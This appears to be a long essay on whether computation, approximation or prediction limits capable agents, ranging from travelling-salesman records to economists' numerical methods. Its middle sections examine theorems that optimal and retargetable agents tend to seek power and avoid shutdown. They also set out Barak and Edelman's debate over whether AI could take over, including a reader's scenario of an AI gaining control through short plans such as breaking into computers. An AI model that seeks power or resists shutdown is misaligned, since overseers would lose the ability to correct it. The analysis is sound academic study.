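Gwern points out that the proofs of hardness concern exact answers to every case, and an agent can settle for less. The standard illustration is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, and for 1,904,711 cities the number of possible tours has about 11 million digits. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, the best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres long. A separate calculation proves that no tour is shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres, so Nagata's is at most 0.0471% (about 3,500 kilometres) longer than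 the shortest.

The record tour from September 2003 was already within 0.07% of the same lower bound, and 22 more years of work shortened the tour by only another 0.02%. Finding a tour and proving that it is the shortest takes much more computation. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues used 250 years of computer time to find the shortest walk through 49,687 British pubs.

In the travelling salesman problem, however, the cities do not move and nothing depends on chance. Gwern also cites a case closer to planning, a 2012 program by Jussi Rintanen that translated planning problems into logical formulas and searched for values that made the formulas true. On a satellite-scheduling problem with 5,185 state variables and 989,250 possible actions, it found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Even with only two values per variable, the problem would have more than 10¹⁵⁶⁰ states. But the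 program needed only to find some plan that reached the goal, and the actions had deterministic effects. The result shows that a large number of variables does not by itself make planning infeasible, but it is not evidence about finding the best plan under uncertainty.

An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly does well once its owner paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor.

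Gwern also denies that the best agent will be only slightly ahead of its rivals, since complexity classes ignore constant-factor speedups, such as those from better code or specialised chips, and a powerful agent can acquire more computers. More computers help little if each added variable doubles the work, but if the work grows as n², a million times the computing power allows problems a thousand times as large. Gwern's objection is therefore strong for approximate methods that run in polynomial time but weak for exact planning.

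In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture about hard problems, would limit brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, machines would not have to solve arbitrary hard problems quickly. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, describes human mathematics as a hit-or-miss activity that relies on such heuristics and seldom deals with arbitrary questions. But he warns that explicitly asking for optimal solutions often leads people to the hard instances, which complicates Gwern's case. An agent that pursues the last fraction of a per cent of value may meet difficulties that an agent with modest aims would not.

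Gwern disputes the claim that slightly better solutions have only small consequences, arguing that small advantages decide contests and accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. The difference implies an expected score for Komodo of about 94% in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

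A tour within 0.05% of the shortest may be good enough for a traveller because the last 0.05% is worth almost nothing to them. In a contest, such a small difference might decide who wins, so the gap between approximate and exact planning could matter a great deal. However, a player in a contest only has to be better than its opponents, which is an easier standard than being close to perfect. Whether an approximate plan is good enough therefore depends on what the agent is rewarded for.

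Someone can accept that computation is no longer the obstacle and still doubt that AI is dangerous. On one such view, reinforcement learning has made it possible to optimise with little computation. Economists who once had to stop at five or six variables can now fill their models with agents that optimise better than people. But intelligence also depends on the world in which an agent learns and acts. A language model trained only on text would have goals that concern only text and no reason to seek control over anything else. This doubt was more persuasive before developers connected language models to robots and software tools.

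### Whether a dangerous agent has to be an exact optimiser

Many arguments about dangerous AI describe an agent that maximises some quantity and seizes power because power helps it do so. If exact maximisation is infeasible, these arguments might seem to concern an agent that cannot exist. The best-known theorem on the subject assumes exact planning. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what optimal policies have in common across reward functions in a fully observed MDP with finitely many states.

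They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. Formally, it is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V_R(s) - R(s)\,\big]$$

where R is a reward function drawn at random and V_R is the value function for it. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest so that patient agents do not automatically get larger numbers. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay for good, itself included, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

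The main theorems are about how many reward functions favour one branch of the future over another. Every reward function has a set of versions, made by swapping which state gets which reward. If one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything in another, plus more, then at least as many of these versions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. For an agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited future, most versions therefore favour avoiding any particular dead end when several other places to stay are available. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as such a dead end and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid it.

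The result has exceptions even for perfect planners. An appendix describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The paper also warns that most real tasks are partially observed and that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. Its example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he survives and gets a cherry, or he survives and gets an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table gives the probability of survival under four ways of choosing. Each row covers two of the six assignments, since swapping the rewards of the two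 fruits does not change that probability.

| Reward for death | Rewards for the fruits | Takes the best | Takes the worst | Usually takes the better | Accepts any reward of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The agent that takes the best outcome survives under four of the six assignments, and so does the agent that takes the worst. The noisy agent, which picks each outcome with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, almost certainly survives under the same four assignments as the agent that takes the best. The last agent, a satisficer in Simon's sense, has the weakest tendency to survive. It is more likely to survive than die under two assignments and equally likely to do either under the other four.

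These agents all make different choices when their goals change. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed swap of its settings leads it to the second set whenever the original settings lead it to the first. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because there are two fruits and one way to die. The theorem also covers a very crude approximate planner that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them.

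The theorem does require the agent to have some competence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards the designers assign to the items in the game. A better algorithm that can reach the next three rooms may stay in the first room for a key if the key is worth more than a sword, but if the designers swap the two rewards, it will leave to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue this from the structure of the game, without running the experiment. They speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, and therefore more likely to seek power.

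The curse of dimensionality could still make an agent less dangerous by keeping it from finding routes to power. The earlier paper gives an extreme example in which an agent chooses between two branches. One branch has two outcomes that are easy to reach. The other has three, but to reach two of them the agent must find a single correct action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An exact planner has more power in the second branch, while any agent that learns by trial and error has more usable options in the first. Such an agent would seek power as far as its abilities allow, so it could behave differently from the exact planner.

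Critics mostly dispute the step from these theorems to a prediction. Counting reward functions this way means treating every swapped version as equally likely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's goals one cannot always tell which of its options gives more power. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for danger needs a strong version of the claim that agents with different goals will converge on seeking power,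 and that none of the leading defences of the claim establishes such a version. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner now calls the first paper's focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment, and says the later paper "has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents".

Tarsney's objection would apply equally to an agent with unlimited computing power. If the arguments about power-seeking fail, they probably fail for reasons like his and not because exact planning is infeasible.

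### How good is good enough

The weak point of this view is that "good enough" means little without a measured optimality gap. This gap can be measured for the travelling salesman problem. The length of any known tour is an upper limit on the shortest length, and a relaxed version of the problem, which drops some of the requirements on a tour, gives a lower limit. The University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) uses this approach and reports a tour that is provably within 0.00074% of the shortest, the tightest guarantee for a problem of that size.

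Some planning problems allow the same calculation. One example is the factory with 400 machines, all good at the start, when a budget limits how many the owner can replace in one period. Never replacing any machine respects the budget and is worth about 24,600. Without the budget, the factory splits into 400 separate problems worth 77.1 each, or about 30,800 in total. Removing a restriction cannot lower the best achievable value, so the optimum under the budget lies between these two figures, and never replacing a machine falls short of it by at most about a fifth. The owner can work this out without considering any of the 2⁴⁰⁰ joint conditions, and a better policy would narrow the range.

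The calculation requires a complete model of the factory. For an agent that runs a business, nobody can list all the states and rewards, or construct a relaxed problem that is certain to be at least as favourable as the real one. We can tell from Komodo's rating that it plays far better than Carlsen, but not how often it misses the best move. Likewise, an agent in an open world can outperform every rival without anyone knowing how far it is from the best possible policy.

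## The view that prediction, not computation, is the limit

The owner of the 400-machine factory knew how often each machine wears out, what it earns in each condition and what a replacement costs. The Bellman equation takes such numbers as given. People who hold a third view think the main limit on agents is that they lack these numbers. They argue that a planner with unlimited computing power would still do badly, either because nobody knows the right probabilities and rewards or because the future is too unpredictable for planning to help much.

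The single-machine problem shows how one wrong probability can lead to a bad policy even when the equation is solved exactly. The owner assumed that a good machine stays good with probability 0.8, which made it best to replace a worn one. If the true probability is 0.3, the value of that policy starting from a worn machine is only 32.8, whereas never replacing the machine is worth 40. More sweeps would not reveal the mistake, but records of how other machines wore out might. Even rough records would be enough, because replacement is the better choice whenever the probability is above about 0.44.

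Unpredictable outcomes have a different effect from not knowing the probabilities. When outcomes are close to random, the best possible value is lower even if the owner knows the probabilities, and a simple policy may come close to achieving it.

### Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue from unpredictability in response to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals could take control from humanity. They accept for the sake of argument that such systems will exist and will far outperform today's humans in many fields. But they argue that a takeover also requires that only AI systems with long-term goals be powerful in several key domains. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with AI systems that have only short-term goals.

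On this view, a short-term goal is one whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a win at chess. Maximising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Over a few days, sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones, but further ahead the best forecast moves towards the seasonal average and the sophisticated models lose their advantage. Barak and Edelman expect the same in economies and politics, where large numbers of people react to one another. They call such systems chaotic in a loose sense, meaning small differences at the start grow into large ones. If an error doubles every day, for example, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. They argue that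 beyond some horizon, even a very capable agent predicts no better than a rule of thumb.

Limits on forecasting also limit strategy, because a plan that depends on many moves and countermoves is of little use if nobody can foresee them. Extra intelligence should therefore help most over medium time horizons, where the outcome is neither obvious nor impossible to predict. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI has the least to gain over people in long-range strategy.

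They also argue that long-range strategy is hard to learn because few attempts reach a distant reward. If an agent is rewarded only at the end of a 100-step task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts reach the reward. A company also can't go back to an earlier point and try a different move, as a chess program can.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

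Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which it explains in terms that people can check. People make the decision and evaluate the results. An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy, which may have no short explanation and may work only if the company follows it to the end. The board would have to trust it blindly, as a chess player might have to trust a program that sacrifices its queen for reasons that depend on an enormous number of possible moves.

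They thought it plausible that AI advisers would help, but saw little or no evidence that an AI chief executive would. They could not rule out an AI with superhuman intuition about business, but saw no sign of one in the deep learning of 2022.

To support the claim about horizons, Barak and Edelman cite scores that Swedish men in various occupations had received in army entrance tests. The data come from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, but the classification by horizon is Barak and Edelman's own.

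| Occupation | Horizon of decisions | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | Longer | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | Longer | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | Longer | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | Longer | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | Longer | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
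| Doctors | Shorter | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | Shorter | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | Shorter | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | Shorter | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

The leaders earn more than the professionals but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

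Chief executives' scores are weak evidence for this view because they show who gets these jobs, not how much better a more able person would do them. If boards also select for charisma or contacts, chief executives will have lower average scores even if intelligence helps at every level. Barak and Edelman concede that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt it because companies already pay their current ones so much. Scores also rise with firm size among chief executives, which is the opposite of what one would expect on this view if larger firms require longer-range decisions.

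The classification is also open to dispute. A mathematician may spend years on a programme whose value is unclear until the end. One reader of the essay cited Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually completed. The same reader noted that many companies aim at the next quarter and many politicians at the next election. Comparisons among people also cannot show what an ability far outside the human range would achieve.

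### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument from ignorance long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that if a planner had all the relevant facts about an economy, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But no single mind has those facts. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty this week, and an estate agent knows of temporary opportunities. Official statistics leave such knowledge out because they combine items that differ in place and quality.

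A purely logical problem can still be infeasible to solve, as Rust's calculation for an economy with 100,000 goods showed. So Hayek's argument about local knowledge adds an obstacle to planning but doesn't remove the computational one. An AI system used by millions of firms would have access to much more local knowledge than any planning board could in 1945, but only to what people record or tell it.

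The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied Hayek's argument to AI in a 2023 article for Understanding AI, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He argues that more computing power can always make a chess program stronger because chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. Inventing something or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge, which people often have to get by trial and error, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Knowledge is also harder to transfer between tasks than computing power. Knowing French literature, for example, does not help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expects many AI systems with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world.

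The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Lee that a more intelligent designer would need fewer experiments, because it could choose designs that work despite uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This seems right for some inventions, but it leaves open how many experiments would still be needed. A reader also objected that chess is far too large to search, so chess programs rely on rules of thumb too. AlphaZero learned its own by playing against itself. Chess therefore also requires knowledge, but a program can use the rules of the game to generate as much of it as it needs, quickly and with few resources.

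In a review of economic applications, *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, John Rust (2018) asked why so few people and firms use dynamic programming to make real decisions. He concluded that the biggest constraint was not a lack of computing power but the difficulty of learning the structure of the problem, which the Bellman equation takes as given. Firms often cannot say what they want to maximise, and a perfect solution for the wrong objective is like "the right answer to the wrong question". Observers cannot infer a firm's objective from its behaviour without strong assumptions, because infinitely many combinations of rewards and beliefs would explain the same behaviour.

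In a board game, by contrast, programmers know the rules, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A firm would not let an untrained algorithm set its prices for long enough to learn from its mistakes. It would first have to practise in a realistic simulation, and Rust knew of no algorithm that could build one without people. Language models can now write simulation code, but they still need facts about the firm's customers and costs.

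In one case where analysts could get the facts, Rust and George Hall studied a steel company with about 9,000 products, treating each product as a separate problem with two variables. They tested a rule that reorders steel when stock falls below one level and tops it up to another, with both levels depending on the price. In simulations for several products covering 1997 to 2004, the rule raised profits by 12% to 29%, even with a crude method of setting sales prices. The company could have done better by using its own records, so missing data was not its only problem.

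Rust still thinks that computation limits agents. In the same review, he calls the curse of dimensionality an insurmountable obstacle and says reinforcement learning cannot remove it either. He thinks both obstacles help to explain why real applications are rare.

In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the economist Wim Naudé draws a more reassuring conclusion about AI from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, an agent can consider every possible outcome in advance. In a large world, it must deal with some outcomes as they arise. Naudé argues that systems built to maximise expected utility work only in small worlds, so aligning their goals with ours is not an urgent problem. But even if maximising is rational only in small worlds, a trained system may still be capable in large ones, and an agent can make new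 plans as situations arise. Naudé also gives chatbots as an example of narrow AI, a description that no longer fits them.

### Replies to Barak and Edelman

One reader who replied to Barak and Edelman online argued that their essay misapplies chaos theory. Small differences eventually stop mattering in a system that keeps returning to the same range of states, as the weather does. But wealth and technology accumulate and are still far from any ceiling, so small differences in them can grow. If two investors start with the same amount and one earns 5% a year while the other earns 4%, the first will have about 60% more after 50 years, without either having to forecast anything about the fiftieth year.

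Barak answered that simple models capture such trends best, and that the rest is noise that complicated models can't predict. The critic replied that the world contains slow processes as well as fast ones, and an agent can plan for the slow ones first. This exchange is about what Chow and Tsitsiklis call mixing, where the effects of the starting state soon fade. If societies mix quickly, a far-sighted plan gains little, as Barak and Edelman say, but the theorem's lower bound on computation is also smaller. If advantages persist, far-sighted planning is worth more and may take far more computation.

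Other readers argued that an agent can gain control without long-range forecasts if it stays a step ahead of its opponents. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win as a result. An AI with no advantage in ten-year strategy could still make short plans in areas where it is better, such as breaking into computers, and use what it gains to make the next plan. Barak replied that an AI that seeks power but plans no better than people would be one of many such actors and would not dominate the others. Whether it would dominate depends on how far ahead it is in the short term and whether its opponents have equally good tools.

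### Predicting a system and steering it

Someone balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving the hand. A simple model of this is

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t + w_t$$

where x is the distance from the target, u is the agent's correction and w is a random push between −1 and 1. Without corrections, any deviation doubles at every step. Starting from zero, x could be anywhere between −1,023 and 1,023 after ten steps, so a forecast is almost useless. But if the agent observes x at each step and sets u to −2x, the doubling cancels out and only the latest push remains. The deviation never exceeds 1, however long the process runs.

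Steering also works with a less accurate model. Suppose the agent believes that deviations grow by a factor of 1.8 at each step instead of 2. It would predict that a deviation of 1 becomes 357 after ten uncorrected steps, but the true figure is 1,024. If it uses the same wrong factor to choose its corrections, it still keeps the deviation within 1.25.

Hayek described markets in similar terms. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though most of them never learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. He compared these users to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

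A policy in an MDP also steers in this way, so the agent doesn't have to know which states will occur. It does need to know enough about what its actions do to choose between them.

Steering fails when the agent reacts too late or too weakly. If its observations in the example arrive five steps late, it can guarantee only that the deviation stays at or below 63. If its largest possible correction is 10, any deviation above 11 will keep growing whatever it does. An agent also cannot correct a decision it can make only once, such as where to build a dam. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest for commitments that are hard to reverse and whose results take years to appear, and weaker when an agent can act often and see the results quickly.

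### Evidence that would separate the three views

Researchers could test the views in a simulated world by varying an agent's computing power and its information separately. The table shows the results to expect if each view is right about the main limit.

| Change | Computation limits every agent | Approximation is enough | Prediction is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power, same information | Slow gains, with a large gap remaining | Quick gains until the agent is close to the best policy | Gains soon stop, well below what a better-informed agent achieves |
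| Better information, same computing power | Small gains, because the agent cannot make full use of it | Small gains, if the agent already knew enough | Large gains if the facts were missing, and none if the future is close to random |
| Longer horizon | The gap to the best policy grows | The gap stays small | Strong and weak agents perform more alike |

Barak and Edelman asked for research on how noise affects reinforcement learning in models of different complexity. Such tests should also compare agents that can revise their plans with agents that must commit to them at the start. If strong agents lose their advantage only when they have to commit, unpredictability limits forecasting more than control. Forecasting contests and weather models cannot test this, because forecasters do not act on the system they predict.

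A simulation also contains only the facts its designers put in, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much knowledge is missing in a real firm. To measure this, they would have to let agents run real businesses for months or years and give some of them records that the others lack.

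## How economists solve models they cannot solve exactly

Economists write down every probability and reward in a macroeconomic model, so the only obstacle to finding the best plan is computation. But a realistic model may have ten or a hundred state variables, far too many for value iteration on a grid. Economists instead use approximate methods, which all rely on some property of the solution, such as smoothness, and work badly when the solution lacks it.

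### A model with a known solution

William Brock and Leonard Mirman's 1972 growth model is a common test for these methods because it has an exact solution. An economy with capital K produces output zK^α, where productivity z varies at random. A planner divides the output between consumption C and next period's capital K′. The reward in each period is the logarithm of consumption. In the examples below, α is 0.36 and the discount factor γ is 0.96.

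The best plan must satisfy the Euler equation, which follows from the Bellman equation but contains no value function:

$$\frac{1}{C} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha z' K'^{\,\alpha-1}}{C'}\right]$$

The left side is the reward the planner loses per unit saved by consuming slightly less today. The right side is the expected discounted reward from consuming the extra output tomorrow. If the two sides differ, the planner can do better by saving a little more or a little less.

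Suppose the planner always saves the same share s of output. Substituting this rule into the equation gives 1/((1−s)zK^α) on the left and αγ/((1−s)szK^α) on the right. The two sides are equal only if s = αγ, so the best policy is to save 34.56% of output, whatever the levels of capital and productivity. If productivity stays at 1, capital settles at a steady state of about 0.19.

This formula no longer holds after small changes to the model, such as letting some capital survive from one period to the next or using a reward that is not logarithmic (Scheidegger, 2026, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a graduate lecture script).

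### Perturbation around a steady state

Perturbation starts by finding the steady state, the point where the economy would settle without shocks. Differentiating the model's equations there gives the slope of the policy, and differentiating again gives its curvature. The economist then builds a Taylor series, a polynomial that matches these derivatives at the steady state, and uses it to approximate the policy further out.

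The table applies this to the Brock–Mirman model with productivity held at 1. All figures are multiples of steady-state capital.

| Capital now | Exact next capital | First-order approximation | Second-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.791 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.283 | 1.360 | 1.245 |
| 10 | 2.291 | 4.240 | −5.091 |

Near the steady state, the second-order approximation is better than the first-order one. But when capital is ten times its steady-state level, the second-order approximation gives an impossible negative value for next period's capital. Adding more terms would not help, because the series diverges once capital is more than twice its steady-state level. If the economist instead uses the logarithm of capital, the first-order approximation is exact everywhere, because the logarithm of next period's capital is a straight-line function of the logarithm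 of current capital. The choice of variables can therefore matter more than the number of terms.

Perturbation largely avoids the curse of dimensionality. With 100 state variables, a second-order approximation has 5,151 coefficients for each decision, and computing them takes polynomial time. However, the approximation is less accurate far from the steady state, where an economy may be during a deep recession. A first-order policy also ignores the amount of risk, so households in the model save no more when shocks are large than when they are small. Perturbation is also poorly suited to borrowing limits, because a household's saving policy has a kink at the wealth level where the limit starts to bind, and a Taylor series taken elsewhere contains no information about the kink.

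### Projection on polynomials

Projection fits the policy over a range of states. The economist writes the policy as a sum of polynomials with unknown coefficients and chooses as many states as there are coefficients. Requiring the Euler equation to hold at each of these states gives a system of equations, which a computer solves for the coefficients. Bellman and Dreyfus had the same idea of storing coefficients instead of a table. The savings share calculation above was a projection with one unknown coefficient, and it was exact only because the guessed formula had the right form.

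The equation may not hold between the chosen states, so their placement matters. A high-degree polynomial through evenly spaced points can swing wildly near the ends of the range. Economists therefore usually choose Chebyshev points, which are closer together near the ends. This works well for smooth policies, but a kink in the policy causes ripples in the approximation well beyond the kink.

The number of states is the larger problem. A full grid with five points for each of ten variables has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 nodes. Newton's method, the usual way to solve for the polynomial coefficients, uses the derivative of every equation with respect to every coefficient. Storing all these derivatives would take about 760 terabytes, although many may be zero. Limiting the polynomials to a total degree of four leaves only 1,001 coefficients, but the economist then has to decide where to put 1,001 points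 in ten dimensions.

### Sparse grids

In 1963 the Soviet mathematician Sergei Smolyak published a way to place the points. It uses a sequence of increasingly fine grids for each variable. Level 0 is the midpoint of the range, level 1 adds the two ends, and level 2 adds a point between the midpoint and each end, making five. A full grid contains every combination of points from the variables' finest grids. A level-2 Smolyak grid keeps only the combinations whose levels add up to at most 2.

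For ten variables, this leaves three kinds of node:

- the centre, where every variable is at its midpoint (1 node);
- nodes where one variable takes any of its four other values (10 × 4 = 40 nodes);
- nodes where two variables are each at one of their two ends (45 pairs × 4 = 180 nodes).

The total is 221 nodes, about 44,000 times fewer than in the full grid. For d variables the count is 2d² + 2d + 1, so 100 variables need only 20,201 nodes.

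The grid saves this much by ignoring interactions between three or more variables. Suppose each variable runs from −1 to 1 and the true policy is the product of the first three. At least one of those three is zero at each of the 221 nodes, so the policy is zero at every node and the approximation is zero everywhere, even though the true policy is 1 when all three variables equal 1. A finer grid would capture this interaction but could fail to capture one between more variables.

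The theory rules out such failures on fine enough grids by assuming that mixed derivatives are bounded. For sparse grids made of straight-line pieces, the derivative of the policy taken twice in every variable must stay bounded. With ten variables, that is a twentieth-order derivative. If h is the finest spacing, a full grid needs about h⁻¹⁰ points for an error proportional to h². A sparse grid needs about h⁻¹(log 1/h)⁹ points, and its error is larger by at most a factor of about (log 1/h)⁹. The number of variables still appears in an exponent, but that exponent now applies to log 1/h, which grows far more slowly than 1/h as the spacing shrinks.

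In 2017, Johannes Brumm and Simon Scheidegger introduced a version of the adaptive grid method for economic models with kinks. The grid starts coarse. At each new point, the program compares the policy it computes with the value predicted from the coarser grid. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, the program adds neighbouring points in every dimension; otherwise it stops refining there. If a firm invests nothing until demand reaches some level and then invests in proportion to demand, the program adds points mainly around that level.

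This works best when the kink is confined to a small part of the state space. In ten dimensions, a kink may lie along a nine-dimensional surface that runs diagonally across the grid, and the program then has to add points along the whole surface. Brumm and Scheidegger tested their method on models of many countries that have such kinks because firms cannot undo their investments.

Any grid laid over a box also covers states the economy never visits. Scheidegger illustrates this with the largest ball that fits inside a cube. It fills 52% of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. In the ten-variable Smolyak grid, 180 of the 221 nodes lie outside the ball. The states an economy visits often take up well under 1% of the box around them.

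### Replacing a distribution with its mean

Some models have infinitely many state variables. In Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's 1998 model, a very large number of households save because they cannot insure against unemployment. The economy moves between good times, with 4% unemployment, and bad times, with 10%. To decide how much to save, a household must forecast wages and interest rates. These depend on how much everyone else saves, and therefore on the entire distribution of wealth.

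Krusell and Smith assumed that households use only the mean of this distribution, m, and forecast its next value with the rule

$$\log m' = A + B \log m$$

with one pair of numbers A and B for good times and another for bad times. Their procedure starts with a guess at these numbers. It solves a single household's Bellman equation using the rule as its forecast, and then simulates thousands of households that follow the resulting policy. A regression on the simulated path gives new values of A and B. The procedure repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing, which according to Scheidegger typically takes about 20 rounds.

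The final rule explains more than 99.99% of the variation in next period's mean, and adding statistics such as the variance hardly improves it. The mean works this well because most wealth belongs to households that save nearly the same proportion of any extra wealth. If everyone saves 90% of their wealth, two households holding 50 and 150 save 180 in total, the same as if each held 100. But if households with less than 60 save nothing, the first pair saves only 135, so the mean is no longer enough to predict total saving.

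The method is therefore less reliable when there are several kinds of asset or when many households are at their borrowing limit. Adding more statistics can help, but each one adds a dimension to the grid for the household's problem, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. Forecasts that are almost exact one period ahead can also be much less accurate over many periods. If each forecast of the mean is 0.1% too high and B is 0.96, repeated forecasts end up about 2.5% too high.

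In 2010, Eric Young improved the simulation step by replacing the simulated households with a histogram of the share of households at each level of wealth. The histogram removes the sampling noise that would otherwise disturb the regression. If some households choose to save 1.3 and the nearest grid points are 1 and 2, the method moves 70% of them to 1 and 30% to 2, which keeps their average savings at 1.3.

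Jiequn Han, Yucheng Yang and Weinan E instead use a neural network to learn which statistic of the distribution to track. Their 2024 results, which Scheidegger reports but did not replicate, show a Bellman error 68.9% lower than with the Krusell–Smith method. The learned statistic gives more weight to an extra unit of wealth held by a poor household than by a rich one. The same network given only the mean reduced the error by 61.6%, so most of the improvement came from representing the household's decisions better rather than from using more information about the distribution.

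### Neural networks trained on equation errors

In 2021, Lilia Maliar, Serguei Maliar and Pablo Winant published a general way to solve such models with neural networks. In 2022, Marlon Azinovic, Luca Gaegauf and Simon Scheidegger published a closely related method called deep equilibrium nets.

The network takes the state as input and returns the decisions. At first its decisions are arbitrary. The program simulates the economy under these decisions and records the states that occur. At each state it measures how far the decisions are from satisfying the Euler equation and the model's other conditions. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average squared error. After many adjustments it simulates a new path under the improved decisions and repeats the process.

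A neural network can be trained to approximate a model's solution without examples of correct solutions, because its error can be measured by how far its output is from satisfying the model's equations. The training states come from simulated paths, so little computation goes to combinations of values that rarely or never occur in the simulations. A later section covers proofs that a small network can represent some solutions. Some companies train inventory-control policies on simulated paths in a similar way.

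The curse of dimensionality can still enter through the expectation in the Euler equation. A model of 100 countries has 101 random shocks, one for each country and one that they share. If each shock can take three values, computing the expectation means summing over about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations at every state. Scheidegger recommends a rule that uses 202 carefully chosen combinations. The rule is accurate if the quantity inside the expectation is close to a low-degree polynomial.

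Random sampling is another option, but squaring the error from a single random draw can train the network toward the wrong decision. Suppose the right decision gives an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the expected error is zero, as it should be. The squared error is always 1, and training would push the network away from the right decision to reduce it. One remedy is to draw two independent futures and multiply their errors. The average of this product equals the square of the expected error, which is zero in this example.

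These methods do not guarantee that training will find the best network. Early in training, poor decisions can take the simulated economy into states that a sensible planner would never reach, so programs often begin with a wide range of states. A trained network may also do badly in states that were rare in its simulations, such as a severe crisis.

### Judging accuracy without the true solution

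When nobody knows the true solution, economists check how closely the approximate one satisfies the model's equations. They usually express the error in the Euler equation as a fraction of consumption. An error of 10⁻³ means that a household spends about one dollar too much or too little per thousand, given its plans for next period.

In the Brock–Mirman model, a planner who saves 30% of output instead of the optimal 34.56% has an Euler error of about 13% in every state. The lost value is equivalent to giving up 0.74% of consumption in every period. With an Euler error of 1%, the loss would be only about 0.004% of consumption, because near the optimal policy the loss grows with the square of the error. Small Euler errors in all the states that matter are therefore good evidence of a small optimality gap, although the exact relation depends on the model.

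A Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the economist inserts an approximate value function. It can look small even if the values are far from the truth. For a fixed policy, Rawat gives the relation

$$\text{Bellman error}(s) = \text{value error}(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{value error}(s')\big]$$

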